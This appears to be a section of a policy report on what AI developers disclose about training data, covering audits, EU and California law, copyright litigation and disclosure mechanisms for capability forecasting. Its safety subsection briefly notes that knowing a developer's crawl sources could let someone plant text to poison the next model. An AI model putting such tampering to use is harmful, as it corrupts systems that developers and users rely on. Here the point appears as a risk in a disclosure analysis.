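Domain shares would probably improve forecasts least, although they are the easiest of these facts to publish. They are also the only ones whose value researchers have come close to measuring. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of developers' disclosures, gives credit for reporting the main domains in more detail than "internet data". Liu and colleagues' five categories are about that detailed, so a disclosure that met this standard might remove between 3% and 28% of the forecast error for a base model of ordinary size.

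The share of code is the most useful of these figures. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their pretraining data tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tests than expected for their size. When Liu and colleagues trained their own 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures, the results mostly fit this pattern. So a forecaster who learned that a developer had doubled its share of code to 40% would have reason to raise the forecast for programming and lower the one for common-sense reasoning.

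## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Developers seldom publish how much of their training data is code, or the share of any other type of data. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit of what developers have published about pretraining. It covers 41 entries from 17 model families, where each entry is one model or a group of variants that share a report. An AI model made a first pass at scoring each entry on 24 criteria, with one point for each criterion met, and two researchers then each checked every score.

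### Open-weight and fully open models

The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 27 open-weight entries scored between 1 and 10, and the 14 fully open ones between 14 and 18. Part of this gap exists because publishing the data and code both makes a model fully open and earns points. Scores varied widely on the criteria that matter most to a forecaster.

| Information about pretraining | Open-weight entries that gave it (of 27) | Fully open entries that gave it (of 14) |
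|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer obtained the data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or kind of source | 0 | 3 |
| Training compute | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap with benchmarks | 0 | 0 |

For most open-weight models, then, a forecaster already has the two most useful figures, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The main thing missing is the data's composition, which only 3 of the 41 entries gave in the required form. This matters less for fully open models, since anyone can download the data and measure its composition.

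The criteria are strict, so a disclosure that scores zero can still be useful to a forecaster. Meta's report on its first Llama model lists seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. Its report on Llama 3.1 divides the data into general knowledge (50%), mathematics and reasoning (25%), code (17%) and other languages (8%). Neither report earned the point for composition. The researchers considered Llama 3.1's categories too broad, but Liu and colleagues found that the share of code was the most useful figure for predicting programming scores.

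Llama 3.1 also got no point for training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but did not explain how it measured or estimated this number. A forecaster could still use it, or calculate a similar one from the model's size and token count.

The criterion for benchmark overlap requires a developer to give an overlap figure for every capability test it reports and to state how it measured the overlap. Meta searched Llama 3.1's training data for text shared with several important benchmarks, but not all of them. Even a developer that met this criterion might reveal only contamination, because the usual method looks for identical runs of words and would miss task preparation. A developer could truthfully report no overlap with GSM-8K after training on hundreds of thousands of similar problems.

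### Changes from one release to the next

The audit also compares 24 pairs of successive releases. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9 and then fell to 7 and 3.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points, including one for composition, and lost three others, including one for training compute.

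A developer could score lower without withdrawing information or changing its methods, because the researchers counted an earlier description only if the developer had stated that it still applied. Similarly, if a new report doesn't mention the share of code in the training data, forecasters can't tell whether last year's figure still applies.

Meta has described Llama's training data differently from version to version, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare versions and estimate what a change in data does. It gave shares by source for Llama 1, described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of publicly available sources, and gave shares by category for Llama 3.1. The 4.5% code figure for Llama 1 isn't directly comparable with the 17% for Llama 3.1, because the Llama 1 figure covers only GitHub, and web pages contain code too.

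### Closed models

The audit leaves out closed models and post-training. The best source on both is an annual index of company openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It rated 13 companies on 100 criteria, 34 of which concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, compute and code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34, and Mistral and Midjourney met none. IBM met all 34, so a company can disclose these facts and still sell AI models.

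None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks it reported. Another criterion gives a company a point for listing the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training. Such a list would be close to the list of RL task categories that forecasters could use. Earlier editions gave a similar point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation".

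The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers kept only 9 criteria unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made several of the others harder to meet. Fewer companies also submitted reports on themselves. In 2024, 14 did, often including facts they had never published before. In 2025 only 7 did, and the researchers had to search for public information on the other 6.

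But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the highest. The ratings are for older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are only indirect evidence about the models that surprised forecasters in 2026.

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. The European Union and California have passed laws that require some disclosure.

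### The European Union's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models in this report, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Providers must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put the model on the EU market.

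The template has fields for the provider, the model, the types of data (such as text or images) and the overall size of the training data. It also records the summary's version and links to earlier versions, which would make later changes easier to follow. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that developers who collect data online must also list the websites that supplied the most data. The Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

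The list of websites is probably the most useful part for a forecaster. If programming forums appeared on it for the first time, that would be a reason to expect better code. An outsider could also download pages from the listed sites and train small models on them. But a list of the largest suppliers would miss small collections, such as the few example sentences that changed the result in Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment. It would also miss problems that a developer commissioned privately, since those don't come from a website.

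These limits fit the summary's purpose, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* is to help people with legitimate interests, "such as copyright holders", exercise their rights under EU law. A newspaper needs to know whether a developer used its articles, but has much less need to know whether they made up 1% or 10% of the data, or whether the developer also trained the model on 50,000 spreadsheet tasks.

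The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened a tool for complaints. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative before then.

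Enforcement has since turned to safety. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response and reports that new models are harder to monitor, but not about training data. The same month, several organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, including fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Training summaries have the same weakness, since outsiders can't compare them with the data.

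### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before they offer a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to people in the state. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022 and companies that fine-tune somebody else's model (Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026). It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

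The law lists twelve topics, which Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes. Developers must state

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- what the data does for the system
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
- whether the data includes copyrighted or other protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
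- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

None of these topics requires developers to disclose the share of each kind of data or how much the data overlaps with benchmarks. The question about what the data does for the system could help forecasters most, since a full answer might reveal that a company had bought thousands of tasks to improve its model at office work. The question about synthetic data has the least potential, because if nearly every leading developer uses some, a "yes" doesn't distinguish one model from another.

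AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the California Department of Justice has requested money to do so.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law is too vague, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that they will help consumers choose between AI models.

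The two sides also disagree about how strictly the courts should review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal applied a less demanding test because he thought the disclosures were likely commercial speech. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and he refused to suspend the law.

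xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. It is considering only whether to block the law for xAI while the lawsuit continues, and until it rules, xAI still has to comply.

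Forecasters might not learn much more if California wins. The state's lawyers have defended AB 2013 partly by arguing that xAI has not named any particular trade secret the law would expose, and that general descriptions are enough to comply. If the court upholds the law for that reason, California may find it harder to demand exact shares or a list of training tasks later.

### What the companies have published

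According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary puts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

One test of a summary like OpenAI's is whether it would have reduced any of the surprises in earlier sections. A forecaster who read it would not have learned about the GSM-8K practice problems in GPT-4's pretraining data or about the chess games, because the practice problems would count as public material and the chess games probably would too. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already mentioned publicly available and licensed data. The newer summary adds users, trainers and synthetic data, but a forecaster could have guessed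 all three.

If a developer describes the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra together, that description can't explain any of the difference between their scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *67 posts tagged “training-data”*, found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. The company attributes the data to "publicly available content obtained from the open internet", public data repositories and third parties, and notes that some of the content may be under copyright. It also gives Inkling's size, 975 billion parameters, and the amount of training data, 45 trillion tokens. As in the audit, the developer disclosed the quantity of data but not its composition.

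Microsoft has published far more about its MAI-Thinking-1 model. It explains in a technical paper that it crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and removed adult content, piracy sites and sites with a lot of AI-generated text, which left 794 billion pages. It then added 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl. Microsoft had also advertised the model as trained on "clean and commercially licensed data". This description misled Willison, who at first thought the model might have avoided unlicensed web pages and corrected himself after reading the paper.

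### How the data was selected

Some critics think a more detailed list of contents would still leave out the most important decisions. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the first California summaries vague and argues that outsiders also need to know how and why developers chose the data. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

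Orr mainly wants to hold companies accountable for bias and for the use of people's work. He wants developers to explain their reasons so that others can contest them. The criticism also applies to forecasting, although the reasons are less useful to a forecaster than the selection method and its effect on performance.

Patel and Han's experiment gives an idea of how much data selection can matter. Switching their small models from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, yet a developer could accurately describe either dataset as publicly available internet data.

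## Reasons for withholding data and the disclosures that could meet them

A developer may have good reasons for describing its training data only as public internet text. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it released GPT-4. Other reasons are copyright lawsuits and the risk of spoiling future benchmarks. Each reason rules out some kinds of disclosure but allows others, some of which would still help a forecaster.

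### Commercial value

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune in March 2023 that the company had withheld details of GPT-4 mainly so that rivals couldn't copy it quickly. Two days later Fortune quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason". *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, in Analytics India Magazine, also quotes him as saying that "training data is technology".

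The experiments in earlier sections support him. Better public data saved Patel and Han's small models a lot of compute, and in the CAMEL mixture law experiments, adjusting only the proportions of the data changed a large model's HumanEval score by about 10 points. A rival who learned the best proportions could skip the search for them. The premium that suppliers charge for exclusive rights to RL tasks suggests that some of this material is worth more when competitors don't have it.

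The commercial reason for withholding training data is hard to separate from forecasters' interest in seeing it. The more data contributes to progress, the more a detailed disclosure would teach both forecasters and the developer's rivals.

Secrecy protects developers less than it seems to, because employees move between companies and suppliers sell the same tasks to several developers. This is a better argument for disclosure than the usual one, that some companies, such as IBM, disclose far more and stay in business. IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so its example is weak evidence about what a leading developer would lose.

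Commercial value is a strong reason not to publish purchased data, exact proportions or the methods a developer uses to select web pages. But it only weakly justifies withholding the rough share of code in the training data, or the overlap between a finished model's data and a public benchmark, because neither would let a rival rebuild the dataset.

### Legal exposure

Orr argues that copyright litigation has given AI developers a reason to be opaque, though OpenAI did not mention lawsuits in its report on GPT-4. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, reports more than 100 US copyright suits against AI companies, most over training data.

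The sums can be large. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied while developing Claude. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But he did not extend this to the pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The court was still considering the settlement in June 2026.

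Anthropic's settlement covers nearly 500,000 works and pays about $3,000 for each. US law generally sets damages between $750 and $30,000 per work when the owner doesn't prove a specific loss. For 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $15 billion. Anthropic's liability depended on where it got its copies, so a plaintiff would want a list of sources.

The law is also unsettled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but only on the evidence in that case. He suggested that authors would often win if they showed that AI-generated works were harming the market for their books. In a third case, a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal cases to build a competing research tool. A developer that publishes its sources today can't know which of these rulings later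 courts will follow.

EFF replies that uncertainty about training data has not kept copyright owners out of court, and that judges have sometimes assumed facts against AI companies when the data was unclear. If so, secrecy protects developers less than they might hope. The Judiciary Committee's staff, who are more sympathetic to owners, point out that an artist whose work isn't widely known has to show that the developer had access to it, and can often learn this only through a lawsuit, which few artists can afford. Secrecy may therefore protect developers mainly from owners without much money.

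A searchable dataset could expose private information about people who never agreed to its use, and a licence may forbid a developer to reveal what it bought. Some developers may not know what their training data contains. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes a 2023 finding by Schaul and colleagues that many companies do not document their training data, even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material. Such a company would have to study its own data before it could describe it to forecasters.

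Legal risk is a reason to withhold the names of works, lists of sources and tools for searching the training text. It is hardly a reason to withhold broad categories, since disclosing that 17% of a model's data was code gives no author grounds to sue.

### AB 412 and the list that may be impossible

Some opponents of disclosure argue that developers couldn't produce a full list of copyrighted training material. They made this argument against AB 412, a California bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. Legislators postponed the bill that July (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*) and took it up again in 2026.

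The 28 May 2026 version of California's AB 412 would have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used, and to make reasonable efforts to identify the others and find the owners. EFF called this impossible. The US Copyright Office offers no way to run mass automated searches, and it may register many photographs as a group with little information about each. An owner may also register a work after the developer has searched. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) adds that companies can register software without making the code public, so a developer might have nothing to compare its data with.

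Industry groups also objected to the bill's use of fingerprints, which are compact summaries that let a computer match two copies of a work. Developers clean and reformat what they collect and don't train on all of it, so finding a book in storage doesn't prove that the model learned from it. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that companies have matched text, images and sound with fingerprints for 30 years, and that any competent engineering team already keeps records of its data.

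The two sides were partly discussing different tasks. A developer can't identify every copyrighted work in a web crawl without a complete register of works and owners, which doesn't exist, but it can check for a particular book if it has the book and a way to search the data. Legislators narrowed the bill in June from the first task to the second. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) would let an owner submit registration numbers and give the developer 30 days to search its data and reply. A developer that still hadn't replied after notice and a chance to correct the failure could owe $1,000 for each day of delay.

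The narrower bill passed the Judiciary Committee by 12 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Another committee held it on 13 August, and it did not advance. The British government has not settled the question either. It said that month, in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still considering what information developers could reasonably provide.

EFF's argument is convincing against a complete list of works and owners, but forecasters don't need one. They want to know how much mathematics a model was trained on and how closely its training tasks resembled a benchmark, which can be worked out without checking copyright records.

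### Safety

Sutskever expected safety to become a more important reason for secrecy as models became more capable, and their capabilities have since grown. A detailed account of training data could cause harm in two ways.

One reason to withhold training data is that disclosing it could reveal dangerous material. Developers sometimes filter out text on sensitive subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did with part of biology. A list of what the filter missed would show which knowledge the model might still have, but a list of what it removed might be worse, because someone who wanted to misuse the subject could use it as a reading list.

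Disclosure could also help someone tamper with the data. A person who knew which pages a developer collects, and when, could plant text there to influence the next model. A small amount might be enough, judging by Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment.

Secrecy also creates a safety risk, because outsiders can't find planted or dangerous text in data they can't examine. It gives only limited protection against tampering, since anyone can guess that developers collect popular websites. Developers can also publish the effect of dangerous material without publishing the material itself. Moonshot published scores with and without the hacking material it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and these were more useful to a forecaster than a list of documents would have been.

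Safety is a good reason to withhold the documents, the exact details of filters and the schedule of future collection, but not to withhold the share of French text or the number of spreadsheet tasks.

### Contamination

If a developer publishes its training tasks, other companies can train on them, which makes any benchmark with similar tasks a poorer test. For the same reason, a developer may keep some tasks private to use in its own evaluations. Test makers also keep tasks private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with most of its games.

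Secrecy also prevents outsiders from discovering contamination that has already happened. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites an informal test of GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, though ten problems are too few to measure the effect precisely.

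Test makers can protect a test without developers hiding their training data. They can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of the test so that developers can filter those files out. But copies on other websites may lack the string, and the filter would miss them. Test makers can also write new questions regularly, though this costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

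Contamination is a reason to withhold individual tasks while anyone is using them, or similar ones, as a test, but not to withhold the number of tasks or the amount of overlap. Keeping the overlap secret makes the contamination problem worse.

### Domain shares in bands

A developer worried about revealing its exact data mixture could publish each share as a range, such as 10–20% code. The ranges should be narrow for small shares and wide for large ones because, under the data mixing laws, the first 10% of code affects a model more than an extra 10% in a mixture that is already half code. Ranges such as 0–1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–40% and over 40% would keep most of the useful information. They would also put a boundary at 20%, near the 20–25% of code above which models tended to program better than expected for their size.

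Meta has already gone further than disclosing shares in bands, by publishing the exact share of each of Llama 3.1's four data categories. Even exact shares would probably improve forecasts only modestly. Bands would help a little less and would miss small collections completely.

Disclosing the share of each type of data as a range has modest drawbacks. A developer has to sort its data into categories, but a random sample is enough. A rival who learned that code made up between 10% and 20% of the data would still have to find the best share within that range. Developers would also need to agree on categories, because "code" can mean only software repositories or every web page with a program on it.

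### Benchmark-overlap reports

To measure overlap, a developer usually cuts each test question into short runs of words or characters and searches the training data for them. It can then report

overlap = questions with a match / all questions

The report is much more useful if it also gives the model's scores on the questions with a match in the training data and on those without one. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 questions have a match. The model gets 90% of those right and 70% of the rest, so its overall score is 74%. If the two groups are equally hard, seeing some of the questions in training added 4 points. A forecaster who had predicted 70% would then know that the model was as capable as expected.

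Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers and found that nine developers gave outsiders enough information about overlap, three of them only after the researchers contacted them. Four of the nine had released their training data, and the other five, including the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had published an analysis of overlap. The October 2026 audit used a stricter standard, and no model earned the point for overlap.

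Exact matching misses translations and paraphrases. It can also produce matches that mean little, such as when the training data contains a news article used in a test but not the question about it. But some matches that look trivial are informative. If the stock wording of law-school admission questions appears in the training data, the model has probably been trained on similar questions. If the developer described the kinds of match it found, its report could reveal task preparation as well as contamination.

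Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to measure the overlap between training and test data with one shared procedure, using the same benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others were, and the researchers blame a lack of incentives. Developers have an obvious reason not to report a high overlap, and they gain little from reporting a low one while their competitors publish nothing.

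### Count queries and yes-or-no filters

Bands and overlap reports cover only the questions that a developer chose in advance. With a query tool, outsiders could look up a phrase of their choice and learn how often it occurs in the training data, without seeing the surrounding text.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a tool that can do this on a very large scale. It sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is

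1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, numbers 5 and 6, and gets 2 without reading the whole corpus. The researchers indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 7 bytes per token, so one for 15 trillion tokens would need about 105 terabytes of storage, a trivial expense for a leading developer.

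Anyone can already use infini-gram to count phrases in open collections such as C4 and the Pile. For ordinary web knowledge, these counts are a good substitute for counts from a developer's own data, so the main benefit of querying closed data would be to find unusual material. Searching GPT-4's training data for "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" would probably have turned up far more chess than the same search of C4, but a forecaster would have had to think of chess before running it.

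Counts can leak text, because someone who knows the beginning of a document can try possible next words one at a time and keep whichever word gives a count above zero. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, warn that repeated queries like this could extract whole documents. A developer could limit the number of queries and refuse to report counts below 100. The chess games would still show up, but the minimum count would hide rare facts, for which counts are most informative.

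Marone and Van Durme propose a more private tool, based on a Bloom filter. It turns each 50-character piece of the training data into several numbers and marks those positions in a long row of bits. To test a new piece, a program calculates its numbers and checks whether all of those positions are marked. Every piece that was added to the filter matches, as do about one in 1,000 pieces that weren't. The filter for the Pile is 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data.

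The filter stores no text and is built only from pieces that don't overlap, so an attacker who knew one piece would have to guess all 50 characters of the next. Marone and Van Durme suggest that even a company with secret data could release such a filter. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 26-gigabyte filter of the training data for StarCoder, a programming model, which its developers put online along with a full search tool. Their data was already open, so they had less to lose than OpenAI would.

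A filter shows only whether a text is in the training data, not how often it appears, so it is less useful than counts for predicting an ability. It is better for checking contamination, because test makers can download it and look for their private questions without sending them to the developer. Marone and Van Durme found a complete document from a 2020 translation test in the Pile this way. But a novelist could use the same filter to look for a chapter of a book, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to release one.

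Fully open models have the most powerful tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It adapts infini-gram to compare an OLMo model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data, including the post-training data, and shows the matching documents in about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data.

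A match doesn't prove that the model got the answer from that line, and the researchers warn against treating it as a cause. They also warn that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted and personal text in the data easier to find. The tool also misses reworded material. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in programs were renamed, OLMoTrace did far worse than another method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

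### Lists of RL task categories

A list of task categories would cover the part of training that outsiders know least about. A developer might report that it used spreadsheet tasks, bug fixes and puzzle games, along with roughly how many of each, when it added them and, ideally, the model's success rates.

OpenAI has made partial disclosures of this kind. It confirmed that it had trained o3 on ARC's public tasks, which helps a forecaster interpret one benchmark score. Its remark about targeted training for GPT-6 Astra is too vague to help much.

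The commercial objection is strong here because a list of training tasks shows which products a developer is working on, and some developers build their own environments partly to hide this. For each benchmark score it publishes, a developer could instead state whether it had trained the model on tasks written to resemble that benchmark, and roughly how many. This narrower disclosure would reveal nothing about other projects. It would come too late to help forecast that score, but it would show whether to expect similar gains on other tests.

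### Confidential access for government evaluators

A developer could also show its data to government evaluators who agree to keep it secret. The evaluators could then run any query on the data, check it for overlap with unpublished tests and ask engineers how they chose it. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it planned to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the EU's AI Office, on request, more detailed information about their training data than the public summary contains.

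Giving evaluators private access to the training data would help outside forecasters only if the evaluators published something, such as forecasts. Suppose two teams with equally good forecasting records predict a new model's scores before its release, and only one team has seen the training data. If, hypothetically, the informed team misses by 6 points on average and the other by 8, the data explains 1 − 6/8, or 25%, of the uninformed team's error. The public would learn that share and the informed team's predictions without learning what was in the data.

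Such a test would be the most direct measurement of how much capability surprise undisclosed training data explains. It would need many scores and several models, because one result could easily be luck. The developer would also have to trust the evaluators' security and accept that some of them might later work for a competitor.

### Delayed publication

A developer could publish a full description of its data a year after releasing a model, when the secret should have less commercial value. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so few competitors would want to copy a year-old model. But developers reuse good data, so last year's collection may be a large part of this year's.

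OpenAI unintentionally gave an example of delayed disclosure when it mentioned the chess games in its training data nine months after releasing GPT-4. That was too late to help forecast the model's capabilities, but regular delayed reports would still help forecasters estimate how much capability a given change in data usually adds.

Delaying disclosure by a year does little to address the other reasons for secrecy, because US copyright owners generally have three years to sue and dangerous material doesn't become safe with age. Training tasks are the exception, since publishing them can't spoil the related benchmarks once those benchmarks are no longer in use.

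### Where the conflict is real

The table shows how strongly each reason counts against each form of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Commercial value | Legal exposure | Safety | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shares in bands | Weak | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Benchmark-overlap report | Weak | Weak | Almost none | None if it leaves out the questions |
| Count queries | Moderate | Strong for rare text, weak for counts above a minimum | Moderate unless the tool blocks some topics | Weak, but the developer may see private test questions |
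| Yes-or-no filter | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | None if people can download it |
| List of RL task categories | Strong | Weak | Weak if categories are broad | Weak |
| Confidential access | Weak if security is good | Moderate | Weak if security is good | Weak |
| Full description after a year | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak once the tests are out of use |

Forecasters could probably learn more about a new model's abilities from a detailed list of its RL tasks than from any other public disclosure, but publishing the list would hurt the developer commercially by showing rivals where to invest. Tools for searching the training data create a legal problem, since any tool precise enough to find one benchmark question can also find one paragraph of a novel.

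None of the four reasons is a strong objection to bands or overlap reports, yet most developers publish neither. Zhang and colleagues' experience suggests that developers have little to gain by going first. A common rule would remove that problem, because no company would be alone in reporting an embarrassing overlap.
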